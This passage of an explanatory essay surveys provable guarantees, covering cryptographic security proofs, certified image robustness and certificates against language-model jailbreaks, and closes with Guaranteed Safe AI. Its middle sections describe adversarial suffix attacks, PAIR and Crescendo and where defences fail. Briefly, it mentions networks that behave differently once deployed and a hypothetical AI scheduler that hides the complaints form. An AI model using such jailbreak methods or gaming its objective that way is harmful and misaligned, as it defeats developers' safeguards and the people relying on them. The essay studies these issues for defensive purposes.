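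Careful rounding inside the verifier does not account for rounding in the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the calculations used to run them and behave differently once deployed. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Like the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, these networks need a dishonest designer. Szász and colleagues also argue that bounding the output of a deployed network takes far more computation than bounding that of the ideal one. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network to coarse values, so that every program that runs it gets exactly the same result.

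The annual verification competition has had the same problem. Judges used to accept counterexamples whose inputs slightly exceeded the stated limits, so a proof and a counterexample for the same claim could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the limits exactly, and that the judges run the network on one fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of violating the claim by no more than 0.0001, the entrant gets the points, but the counterexample does not refute anyone else's proof. The right answer in cases this close to the boundary still depends on the software.

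### Attacks outside the definition

A side channel is information that leaks from a device while it computes, such as the time it takes, the power it uses or the error messages it returns. The two-message game from the cryptography section doesn't model running time or error messages, so a cipher can be secure in that game and still leak secrets through them.

Koblitz and Menezes trace how this happened repeatedly to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk published a mathematically correct proof that the way TLS combined encryption with tamper protection was secure, but his model left out the padding, the filler that brings a message up to a standard length. Two years later, researchers recovered parts of messages by observing whether a server rejected an altered message because of its padding or its tamper check. A revised version of TLS made the two kinds of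 rejection take almost the same time. In 2011 another group published a proof that included padding. Its mathematics was also correct, but it assumed that all rejections look identical. In 2013 an attack exploited the small remaining time difference, and TLS dropped this mode of encryption in 2018.

Koblitz and Menezes think it is hopeless to look for a definition that covers every side channel, and recommend countermeasures against each known one. These countermeasures can conflict. For example, dummy steps hide how long a calculation takes, but an attacker who can cause faults in the device may learn which steps are dummies, because a fault in a dummy step does not affect the result.

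A definition can also become inadequate because people find new uses for a scheme. The usual definition of a secure digital signature dates from 1984 and requires that nobody can forge another person's signature. It does not rule out a cheat creating a new key that makes someone else's existing signature appear to be the cheat's own. This mattered little for signing letters, but in an online lottery it would let the cheat claim another player's winning ticket. In 2015 researchers found this weakness in a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which vouches for the identity of websites, and the developers fixed it before release.

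For image classifiers, the perturbation ball leaves out many changes that people consider minor. Raising every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by a tenth of the full range makes it only a little brighter but moves it an l2 distance of 39, far beyond the radii that anyone certifies on ImageNet. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports that random brightness changes of up to 40% lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%, without any search for the worst case.

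Li and colleagues extended randomized smoothing to changes such as brightness and rotation. To certify a picture against changes in brightness, the defender classifies many copies with randomly altered brightness. The attacker controls only one number, so the noise does not have to cover all 150,528 dimensions of the picture. Rotation is harder because turning a picture means estimating new values between the old pixels. Li and colleagues therefore check many separate angles and prove a limit on how much the picture can change between one angle and the next. They certified 30.4% of ImageNet pictures against all rotations of up to 30 degrees. These certificates cover only the kinds of change that the defender thought of, so an attacker can look for others.

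In 2020 Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein deliberately altered pictures by more than the certified radius. They made large but smooth changes to the colours and shading, and the pictures still looked natural, but certified classifiers gave wrong answers with certificates attached. The certified radii were often as large as those of unaltered pictures. Each certificate was true, since the classifier's answer was constant within that radius of the altered picture.

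Two years earlier, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had asked which real attackers would stay inside a ball at all. More than fifty papers on defences had assumed that the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations that matched various limits on the attacker:

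| What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to see the change | No convincing example found |
| The content has to survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must not look or sound suspicious | A disguise that has to get past a face-recognition camera while guards are watching |
| The input has to carry a payload | Spam and malware |
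| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Someone pirating a boxing match can crop the picture because viewers don't mind, and a spammer designs an image from scratch instead of altering a random one. Gilmer and colleagues also discuss the favourite example in the literature, in which someone subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it would be much easier. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

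A certificate remains true when attackers can make larger changes to an input than it covers, but those attackers may have no reason to use the attacks it rules out. This objection is weaker where attackers can make only small changes, but Gilmer and colleagues found no system in which the changes had to be invisible.

### Idealised ingredients

Some security proofs replace a real component with an ideal one. The most common example is the hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short, random-looking string. In the random oracle model, cryptographers assume that the hash function really is random, so nobody can predict anything about its output without asking for it.

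Many proofs of this kind concern a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir invented in 1986. It starts with an exchange in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true, for instance that a long program produced a certain output. The prover first commits to the details of the computation. The verifier then asks random questions about it, which a cheating prover would probably fail to answer. The questions must be random because a cheating prover who knew them in advance could prepare a commitment to suit them.

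Fiat and Shamir removed the need for a conversation by letting the prover compute the questions as a hash of the commitment. If a cheating prover changes the commitment to fit the questions, the questions change too. The prover can then publish a single proof that anyone can check. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering, blockchains rely on such proofs because thousands of computers can check the same one.

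Researchers had long known of protocols that are secure with a truly random function and insecure with every real hash function, but all of them were artificial. In their survey, last updated in 2021, Koblitz and Menezes dismissed these protocols as contrived and called the random oracle model relatively harmless. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, then broke a standard protocol that people use in practice. For any hash function, they can construct a program and a valid-looking proof of a false statement about that program. They can also rewrite an existing program so that it computes exactly the same results but lets a dishonest prover "prove" that it gave any output the prover chooses.

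The model left out the possibility that a program contains the hash function. A truly random function has no short description, so nobody could write it into a program, but every real hash function is a short piece of code. Cryptography Engineering points out that some systems need such programs to prove that a computer has checked an earlier proof, because the check involves computing the hash.

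In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier does not expect the result to lead to practical attacks, because it still applies only in "highly contrived" situations. He considers it important because it rules out any general proof that Fiat-Shamir is secure. The attack depends on a specially written program, so the danger is greatest where people accept proofs about programs written by strangers.

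Randomized smoothing also has an idealised ingredient, its Gaussian noise. The theorem works because noisy copies of two neighbouring pictures overlap heavily, so the vote on one limits how much the vote on the other can differ. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this can fail on a computer. When a computer adds noise to a pixel, rounding leaves traces of the original value in the last digits. A classifier can use these traces to tell noisy copies of one picture from those of its neighbour. In the paper's smallest example, where the input is a single number, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.26, but a point only 0.82 away gets a different answer.

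Voráček and Hein also built a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, sorted into two groups. It had a certified accuracy of 100% at an l2 radius of 3, although every picture had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could use such a classifier to deceive a regulator whose test pictures had leaked, and compare this to the car makers whose diesel engines detected emissions tests.

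In both cases, the idealized component in the model hides information that the real one reveals, and someone has to build a program or a classifier to exploit that information. The smoothing problem is much easier to repair. Voráček and Hein give a procedure for images that is sound on real computers and takes almost no extra time. The procedure made little difference to the certificates for the ordinary classifiers they tested.

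### Mistakes in the proof itself

Published security proofs contain errors surprisingly often. Koblitz and Menezes list ten major ones, most of them from the field's two leading conferences. A gap in the proof for OAEP, a standard way to prepare messages for public-key encryption, went unnoticed for seven years. OCB2, a scheme for encrypting messages and protecting them from tampering, appeared in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009. Researchers found practical attacks on it in 2018. Koblitz and Menezes blame the publishing system for many of these errors, because researchers write for conference deadlines and put the proofs in appendices that reviewers are not expected to read.

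Checking a proof by computer can catch such gaps, but the computer checks only what people have written down. In 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found that an attacker could mislead one party in TLS 1.3 about whom it was talking to. Researchers had already analysed the protocol by hand and with automated tools, but they had overlooked this case.

A proof can also be correct but too loose to be useful. The Blum-Blum-Shub generator produces pseudorandom bits by repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a large number n. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring n. An asymptotic theorem gives the number of bits a designer can safely take from each squaring as n grows, and people had read it as allowing nine bits when n has 768 bits. Koblitz and Menezes put these numbers into the best exact versions of the theorem. In one version, the limit on the attacker's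 running time came out as a huge negative number, so that version did not guarantee security against any attacker.

Looseness is easier to notice in a robustness certificate than in a cryptographic proof. A verifier fails to certify the image if its bounds are too loose. In cryptography, the user sees the same reassuring theorem whether or not it guarantees any security at the key length in use.

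The bigger risk for certificates is a bug in the verifier. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, and no other entrant could find a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because Marabou used another program incorrectly.

Verifiers are hardest to check on the problems where they are most needed, because nobody knows the right answers to those problems. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training networks to have adversarial examples at known locations. They chose a point in the ball around an input and trained the network to misclassify that point, while using adversarial training to make the rest of the ball as safe as possible. The two aims conflict. If the network is too confident about the wrong answer at the chosen point, attacks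 tend to find it, so the training lets the wrong class win by only a small margin. Zhou and colleagues then discarded every case where a stronger attack found a counterexample.

The tests use 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Any verifier that certifies a ball of inputs containing one of these counterexamples must have a bug. The tests exposed bugs in three leading verifiers: Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. A verifier that passes may still have other bugs, since the networks are small and use only common types of layer.

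Zhou and colleagues mixed in ordinary problems so that developers could not assume that every ball contained a counterexample. But according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in the version used in the 2025 competition had a counterexample, and the description told entrants so. The competition's scoring discourages false claims, since a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. However, a false proof brings no penalty if nobody finds a counterexample.

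A more thorough solution is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. Some researchers have built such verifiers, but Zhou and colleagues note that the technique works only with particular verifiers.

### What a certificate tells its user

Koblitz and Menezes worry that the word "proof" gives non-specialists a false sense of security and discourages further study of a scheme. Cullen and colleagues have the same worry about "certified". They argue that current certificates may provide more "security theater" than security, because someone who trusts them may neglect other protections.

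Their main argument is that a certificate doesn't show whether an attacker has already altered the input, since adversarial examples can have certificates too. The extreme case is their constant classifier, which gives every input the same answer. Suppose the answer is always "panda" because 75% of the noisy copies of any picture are classified that way. With noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every picture a certified radius of 0.34, but neither the answer nor the radius depends on what the picture shows.

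The example undermines the certificate of a single picture more than it undermines published results. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the constant classifier would have a certified accuracy of only 10%, so its poor performance would be obvious. Test results also limit how often a useful classifier can certify wrong answers. The diffusion method of Carlini and colleagues, with σ = 0.5, classified 77.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly and certified 67.8% as correct at radius 0.5. At most 22.9% of the pictures can have received a wrong answer with a certificate, so at least about three-quarters of the certified answers were right. This bound applies to unaltered pictures like those in the test set, but an attacker can choose pictures that receive wrong certified answers, or make new ones.

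A certificate is also useful when a picture may already have been altered. Suppose a picture arrives with a certified radius of 0.5. If an attacker changed it by no more than 0.5, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier would have given the original the same answer. The user still can't tell whether an attack took place. If the answer is wrong, either the classifier would have misclassified the original too or an attacker changed the picture by more than 0.5.

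Cullen and colleagues accept that the network's answer stays constant if the attacker changes the input by no more than the certified amount. Their objection is therefore strongest when the attacker exceeds that limit, as in the experiments of Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein. They think the only reliable information a user can act on is that an input has no certificate. Even that may be of little use where most images lack one.

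They add that certificates can help attackers, who can skip the certified ball when searching for adversarial examples. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, which would hinder an attacker who can only submit pictures and read the answers. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, however, a designer should assume that the attacker has the network and can compute the certificates.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certificates based on distances such as l2 and l-infinity in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. They concede that few practitioners use certified defences and that the ball of allowed changes is a poor model of real attackers, because it excludes changes that attackers can make and assumes full control over every pixel, which many attackers lack. But they regard robustness inside the ball as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, and argue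 that nobody can write down an exact definition of when two pictures have the same meaning. Certification also ends the cycle of new defences and new attacks, at least for the attacks it covers.

Mangal and colleagues distinguish three things that people call a certified defence: training against a proven bound, measuring certified accuracy on a test set, and checking each input as it arrives and refusing those that fail. Only the last gives the user of a deployed system a guarantee about the current input, the same guarantee as for the picture with a radius of 0.5. They also cite analyses of machines that steer by camera, in which a more robust classifier made the whole system provably safer, and the classifier's certificate was one part of a larger argument about the machine.

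Certified robustness is harder to defend as a minimal requirement while it reduces accuracy so much. Mangal and colleagues argue that this loss is not inevitable, because a classifier can be accurate, robust and easy to certify when the classes are far enough apart, as Yang and colleagues' result suggests. Present networks are far from this ideal. When trained for an l2 radius of 1, even the largest LipNeXt network misclassifies most unaltered ImageNet pictures. Gilmer and colleagues describe several attackers who may submit any photograph, and such an attacker could defeat this network without altering a pixel.

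## Certificates for language models

People who attack a chatbot can usually type whatever they like. They often attempt a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. The prompt may look like gibberish, because it doesn't have to convince a human.

A certificate for text still needs an exact set of allowed changes, but pixel distances do not apply to words. Researchers instead limit how many characters or tokens (words or parts of words) the attacker may change, or how many tokens the attacker may add. A limit on added tokens suits a common attack in which a program searches for a suffix, text added after a harmful request to make the model comply. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with suffixes of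 only 20 tokens.

The number of changed words tracks meaning even less closely than pixel distance does. "Tell me how to pick a lock" and "Explain ways of opening doors without keys" are requests for much the same thing but share no words, so a paraphrase can lie outside any small set of changes. Replacing "lock" with "melon" in the first request changes only one word but makes the request harmless.

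### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues put a filter in front of the chatbot, a separate program that labels a text harmful or safe. Against suffixes, their method has three steps:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, then delete the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

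Suppose the filter labels a request harmful, and an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions that the method checks is then the original request, so the method rejects the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter cover them all. This proof does not depend on how the filter works or how the attacker found the suffix.

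The certified accuracy equals the share of unaltered harmful requests that the filter detects, however large d is. Kumar and colleagues measured this share on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, detected 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, detected all 120 requests they had set aside for testing.

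A larger d makes erase-and-check more likely to reject harmless prompts, because the filter has more chances to raise a false alarm. For example, "How do I kill a child process?" is an ordinary programming question, but erase-and-check also runs the filter on "How do I kill a child". At d = 20, the method accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. These figures matter as much as the certified accuracy, since a filter that rejected every prompt would have a certified accuracy of 100%.

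The method becomes expensive when the attacker can add tokens elsewhere in the prompt. For a prompt of 100 tokens in total, up to 20 of them added by the attacker, the number of versions to check is:

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10^20 |

In tests with scattered tokens, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover two added tokens and 28 seconds to cover six.

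Erase-and-check covers only text added to a request. The filter may not recognise a harmful request that an attacker has reworded, and Kumar and colleagues leave such changes for future work. The theorem also applies only to the filter's label, so it guarantees nothing about how the chatbot answers the 8% of harmful requests that Llama 2 missed.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied the vote from randomized smoothing to the chatbot itself, with random characters in place of Gaussian noise. The defence makes several copies of the prompt, randomly replaces some characters in each, and sends them all to the model. Another program classifies each reply as harmful or harmless. If more than half are harmful, the defence returns one of the harmful replies. Otherwise it returns a harmless one.

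The defence works because suffixes found by a search program are fragile. Robey and colleagues tested suffixes that succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% of the time against Llama 2. After they replaced a tenth of the characters in each suffix, both success rates fell below 1%.

The certificate assumes that every suffix has some threshold k, such that the attack fails whenever k or more of the suffix's characters change and succeeds whenever fewer do. The chance that the attack fails on one copy of the prompt can then be calculated from character counts. In Robey and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, of which 95 belonged to the suffix. If the defence replaces 10% of the characters, it makes 16 replacements, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 8, the attack fails on a single copy with probability 0.78, and a vote among ten copies stops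 it with probability 0.99.

This calculation helps choose the number of copies only if k is known. Nobody can calculate k for a suffix they have never seen, and an attacker can search for one with a large k. Randomized smoothing for images does not need this kind of assumption about attacks.

Attacks written in ordinary language are a problem because a persuasive sentence still works with a few typing errors in it. Against Vicuna and GPT-4, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes persuasive prompts for another.

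The assumption also fails for the suffixes it was designed for. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often suffix attacks on Llama 2 still worked after k random replacements, and fitted a curve:

success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The curve of attack success against the number of changes levels off at 1.3% instead of falling to zero. A November 2025 paper therefore proposed a weaker assumption, that after k or more changes the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.05, the curve gives k = 6. In the paper's example of a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, each copy stops the attack with probability at least 0.93. By the paper's formula, a vote among ten copies would fail about once in 50,000 times.

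That figure depends on every suffix having a success rate of at most 5%, but the curve shows an average over many suffixes. Suppose that one suffix in twenty survives nearly all random changes and the others survive none. The average is still 5%, but the vote nearly always fails against that one suffix, however many copies the defender makes, so the overall failure rate is about one in twenty. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, and they tested only two models, each with seven billion parameters.

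### The knapsack bound

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, prove a bound without assuming anything about how attacks fail. They certify a detector, which is a language model instructed to label prompts as harmful or harmless. The defence makes many noisy copies of the prompt by masking each token with probability β or replacing it with a random one. It flags the prompt if the share of copies labelled harmful reaches a threshold.

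The version with masks is the easiest to follow. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. With probability β^d, the noise masks all d of them, and the noisy copy is then one that the original prompt could equally well have produced. In every other case, a worst-case detector might label the copy harmless. This gives

guaranteed share of "harmful" labels = original share − (1 − β^d)

For other kinds of noise, Chen and colleagues compare the calculation to packing a knapsack. Each possible noisy text is an item whose weight is the probability that the original prompt produces it and whose value is the probability that the altered prompt does. In the worst case, the texts the detector labels "harmful" have a total weight equal to the original share of "harmful" labels and the lowest possible total value. To find this case, one packs the items with the least value for their weight first. With Gaussian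 noise, the same procedure gives the radius of Cohen and colleagues.

The guaranteed share shrinks quickly. If β is 0.1 and the detector labels every copy of the original harmful, the guaranteed share is 10% after one changed token, 1% after two and 0.01% after four. A majority vote could not certify even one changed token. Chen and colleagues therefore flag a prompt if the detector labels as few as 46 in a million copies harmful. They set this threshold by trying harmless prompts, but have no independent estimate of how many harmless prompts it would reject. At a threshold of 10% or 50%, the average radius in their comparison fell to zero.

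The average certified radius on 50 AdvBench requests, with random replacements at β = 0.1, was 2.02 tokens for a detector built on GPT-4o and 1.02 tokens for one built on Vicuna. Each certificate required a million noisy copies.

A radius of two tokens may be close to the largest desirable for such short requests. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens would have to change to remove the harmful meaning, and estimated that the meaning survives any change of up to 2.12 tokens on average. A detector with a much larger radius would have to flag some harmless requests, just as an image classifier with too large a radius has to mislabel some pictures.

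One test against suffix attacks used a detector built on Llama 3. The procedure left the first ten tokens of the prompt unchanged, added padding at the end and applied noise with β = 0.25 to everything after the tenth token. The average radius was 6.41 tokens. The radius is the number of tokens an attacker can replace in the noisy part, not the length of a suffix an attacker can add.

More noise makes this radius larger but less meaningful. It rises to 11.47 at β = 0.5 and becomes infinite at β = 1, where the noise replaces everything after the tenth token. The detector's output then depends only on the first ten tokens, so no change to the rest of the prompt can affect it.

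The certificates also do not cover insertions and deletions. A new word at the start of a prompt shifts every later token by one place, so almost the whole prompt counts as changed when changes are measured by the number of replaced tokens.

### Over a conversation

A conversation gives the attacker many chances. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, start from a simple bound. If the model stays safe in each turn with a probability of at least p, whatever an allowed attacker writes, it stays safe for k turns with a probability of at least p^k. For p = 0.95, the guarantee falls quickly:

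| Turns | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.08 |

To guarantee 0.9 over 50 turns, p would have to be 0.998. This still loses 0.002 per turn, compared with perhaps 2^−80 per message for a cipher.

If the turns are independent, safety can decline at this rate, so a better bound needs an assumption about how conversations develop. Liu and colleagues represent each conversation as a point in a space with a safe and an unsafe region. Their assumption, called safety persistence, is that from every safe point and against every allowed attacker, the conversation has a probability of at least β of both staying safe on the next turn and keeping at least a fixed fraction of its distance from the unsafe region. The probability of staying safe for k turns is then at least β^k.

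Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement whenever β is larger than p, but their definitions rule that out. Every turn that meets both conditions is a safe turn, so β is at most p, and β^k is at most p^k. For Llama 2 they report a β of 0.79 and a p of 0.78, a difference that can only be estimation error.

β was estimated by sampling 100 turns in each of several clusters of similar conversations. A random sample measures an average, but persistence is a claim about the worst safe point and the worst allowed attacker. The sample is also small. Even if all 100 turns went well, they would show only that the probability is at least 0.97 per turn at 95% confidence, or 0.22 over 50 turns.

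The reported guarantees are modest. For GPT-4o they are 0.55 over five turns and 0.32 over ten, and for Llama 2 the guarantee is 0.02 over 20. They come from a formula that combines β with separate estimates for staying within a cluster and for moving between clusters. Liu and colleagues derive it by weakening a formula that uses the clusters alone, so it can never give a higher guarantee. Yet for Llama 2 over five turns, they report 0.36 from the combined formula and 0.34 from the clusters-only formula.

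The allowed attacker is also very limited. In the experiments, each message had to be within five character edits of a reference message. Liu and colleagues state that the formal certificate covers only such bounded edits. It therefore leaves out attacks like Crescendo, which moves step by step from an innocent question to a harmful one. One of their scripts starts with home improvement and ends with a tutorial on picking locks. GPT-4o stayed safe in 62% of ten-turn conversations of this kind. That is well above 0.32, but scripts written in advance can't show what a more inventive attacker would achieve.

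### Two "guaranteed" defences from 2026

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step to SmoothLLM. After damaging each copy of the prompt, the defence corrects its spelling, paraphrases it or rewrites it in some other way. The theorem concerns the vote. It guarantees that the vote among N copies ends in a refusal with a probability of at least 1 − ε, provided that

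probability of a refusal for each copy ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

For ten copies and a target of 95%, the bound requires each copy to draw a refusal with probability 0.89, but an exact calculation shows that 0.70 would be enough.

The larger problem is that the theorem doesn't show that any jailbreak meets this condition. An attacker who finds a prompt that still works after damage and repair wins the vote. Lin and colleagues assume that the probability of a refusal rises at least in proportion to the amount of damage, and they call the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant is only an upper limit on that rate, so it can't guarantee an increase.

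Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a random part of the user's message from the model and take a vote on whether to refuse or comply. Their certificate applies to this decision and covers attackers who replace tokens in the user's message. It needs no assumption about how attacks fail. Let ρ be the probability that the defence hides every token the attacker replaced. According to the theorem, the decision is safe if the winning answer leads by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof establishes this only for a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ).

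In the main experiments, the model sees 70% of the message, so ρ is 0.3 for a single replaced token. The condition in the proof requires a lead of 140 percentage points, which is impossible, so the proof can't certify even one token. This agrees with the knapsack bound, which also certifies nothing for a majority vote when the noise leaves most tokens visible. Cheng and colleagues report an average radius of 14.6 tokens, but even the theorem's condition could certify at most seven tokens with the 100,000 votes they used.

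The defence may still work well in practice. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, it lowered the success rate of a suffix attack on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. But this evidence is empirical, and the certificate does not strengthen it.

### Bounds on the average failure rate

A statistical bound limits how often a system fails on prompts from a fixed source, but it does not cover the worst case. A tester draws prompts at random, counts the failures and calculates the highest failure rate consistent with the count. For example, a DistilBERT filter recognised all 120 harmful requests in its test. If these were a random sample of the harmful requests from a source, the filter misses at most 2.5% of such requests, with 95% confidence.

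A statistical bound on a model's failure rate doesn't require a measure of distance between texts or access to the model's internals. It works for models of any size and for any behaviour that a judge can score reliably, including whole replies. But very low failure rates take many prompts to establish, with a limit of one in a million requiring about three million prompts without a failure. Even then, an attacker can choose the rare prompts that cause failures.

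Erase-and-check combines a statistical bound with a worst-case one. Its guarantee is an average over harmful requests, but it holds for every suffix of up to d tokens, even if the attacker chooses a different suffix for each request. With DistilBERT as the filter, the method should therefore catch at least 97.5% of harmful requests from the same source, with any such suffix. The 97.5% doesn't apply to requests that attackers reword, because those come from a different source.

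## What a guarantee of aligned behaviour would need

A robustness certificate guarantees that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs close to a given one. It doesn't guarantee that the system will act as people intend, which is usually what people who worry about AI want to know. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to place its orders, and a flaw in training makes the agent favour one supplier whatever the price. A certificate might correctly prove that no small change to a request alters the agent's choice, but this would only mean that the agent keeps favouring that supplier when the request changes slightly.

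A tiny edit to the input should also sometimes change an agent's behaviour. "Delete the backups" and "Don't delete the backups" differ by one word, and an agent that treated them alike would be stable under that edit but dangerous.

A guarantee of aligned behaviour would have to cover much more than a certificate does:

| | Robustness certificate | Guarantee of aligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The answer stays the same | The results are acceptable |
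| Inputs | A ball around one input | Everything the system may meet |
| Knowledge of the world | None | What each action would lead to |
| Time | One answer | Every step until the system stops |

### From outputs to outcomes

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a system's outputs and their consequences. A verifier needs only the network to check outputs, but checking consequences also requires a mathematical description of how the world responds.

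One of their examples is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and under what circumstances. A designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then someone needs a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

Designers can replace harm with something easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. For instance, an AI scheduler told to minimise complaints at a hospital might hide the complaints form. Certified training has already produced a mild case of this. The perturbation ball stands in for "changes that don't matter", but the MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues tested at radius 0.4 kept its answers even when people agreed that the digit had changed.

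Writing a specification takes effort even where everyone agrees on the aim. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, is exploring neural networks for tasks such as regulating cooling towers. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that new industrial standards recommend. Safety engineers derive a requirement from a risk analysis. Control engineers turn it into a concrete limit, such as a maximum temperature of 60°C, and specialists in formal methods translate that limit into logic. The three groups use different technical languages and often need several rounds to agree.

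The requirement also has to hold over time, while most verifiers of neural networks check a single output. Suppose a network controls the temperature of a tank, and a proof shows that its errors never shift the temperature by more than 0.1 degrees in one step. If the tank shrinks any deviation by 10% per step, a temperature that starts within 1 degree of the target stays within 1 degree, because a deviation of 1 becomes at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. If the tank instead enlarges deviations by 10% per step, the same errors can add up to a deviation of 116 degrees after 50 steps. The proof about the network is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to show that the tank is safe.

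The first calculation is a small example of a barrier certificate. The engineer finds a set of safe states that the system can't leave in one step, which proves that it will never leave. Fink and colleagues consider the method attractive for temperature control but write that constructing valid certificates for large networks is still an open problem.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of approaches, called Guaranteed Safe AI, that build guarantees about outcomes from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can check. These approaches don't require anyone to understand the AI system, as long as the verifier can check the system's proposed actions.

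The world model, the specification and the verifier can each be more or less rigorous. World models range from black-box simulators, through models that experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete account of what people might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. A robustness certificate would rank high for its proof but low for its specification.

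A specification can be easier to write for a whole machine than for its parts. An engineer can state in terms of positions and speeds that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The proof then has to cover the brakes, the road and the other drivers as well as the network. People are hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the world model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in the set.

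Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε at one in a million and one step per second, this falls to 37% in less than twelve days.

### Objections and replies

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's seventeen authors, replied to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considered the most substantial critiques to be an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds.

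Dickson's main objection is that a proof applies to a simplified model, not to the world. Engineers proved that software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. He adds that a useful model would need detailed data about the present state of the world, which nobody has.

Ammann answers that a model can be reliable without being exact. A sound over-approximation includes everything that could happen, and usually some things that couldn't. For example, a model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody knows the current temperature. Interval bound propagation uses the same idea inside a network, and its bounds can also be too wide to prove anything.

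The two disagree about DNA synthesis machines, which somebody could use to make a dangerous virus. Dickson doesn't expect provably safe machines, because he thinks predicting harm would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann proposes showing only that a virus can't infect people, by having a computer test whether any of its proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only viruses, so a sequence that codes for a bacterial toxin would need its own specification. In a comment on her post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests a simpler approach in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the machine refuses everything else. The proof is then much easier, but only because people have already decided which sequences are safe.

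Dickson also accuses advocates of promising a failure rate of zero where engineers can offer only estimates. Ammann calls this a false choice. A proof can establish, for example, that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 degrees. A weaker proof shows only that an estimate will become correct if the computer runs long enough, so the user can't fully rely on the estimate at any particular moment.

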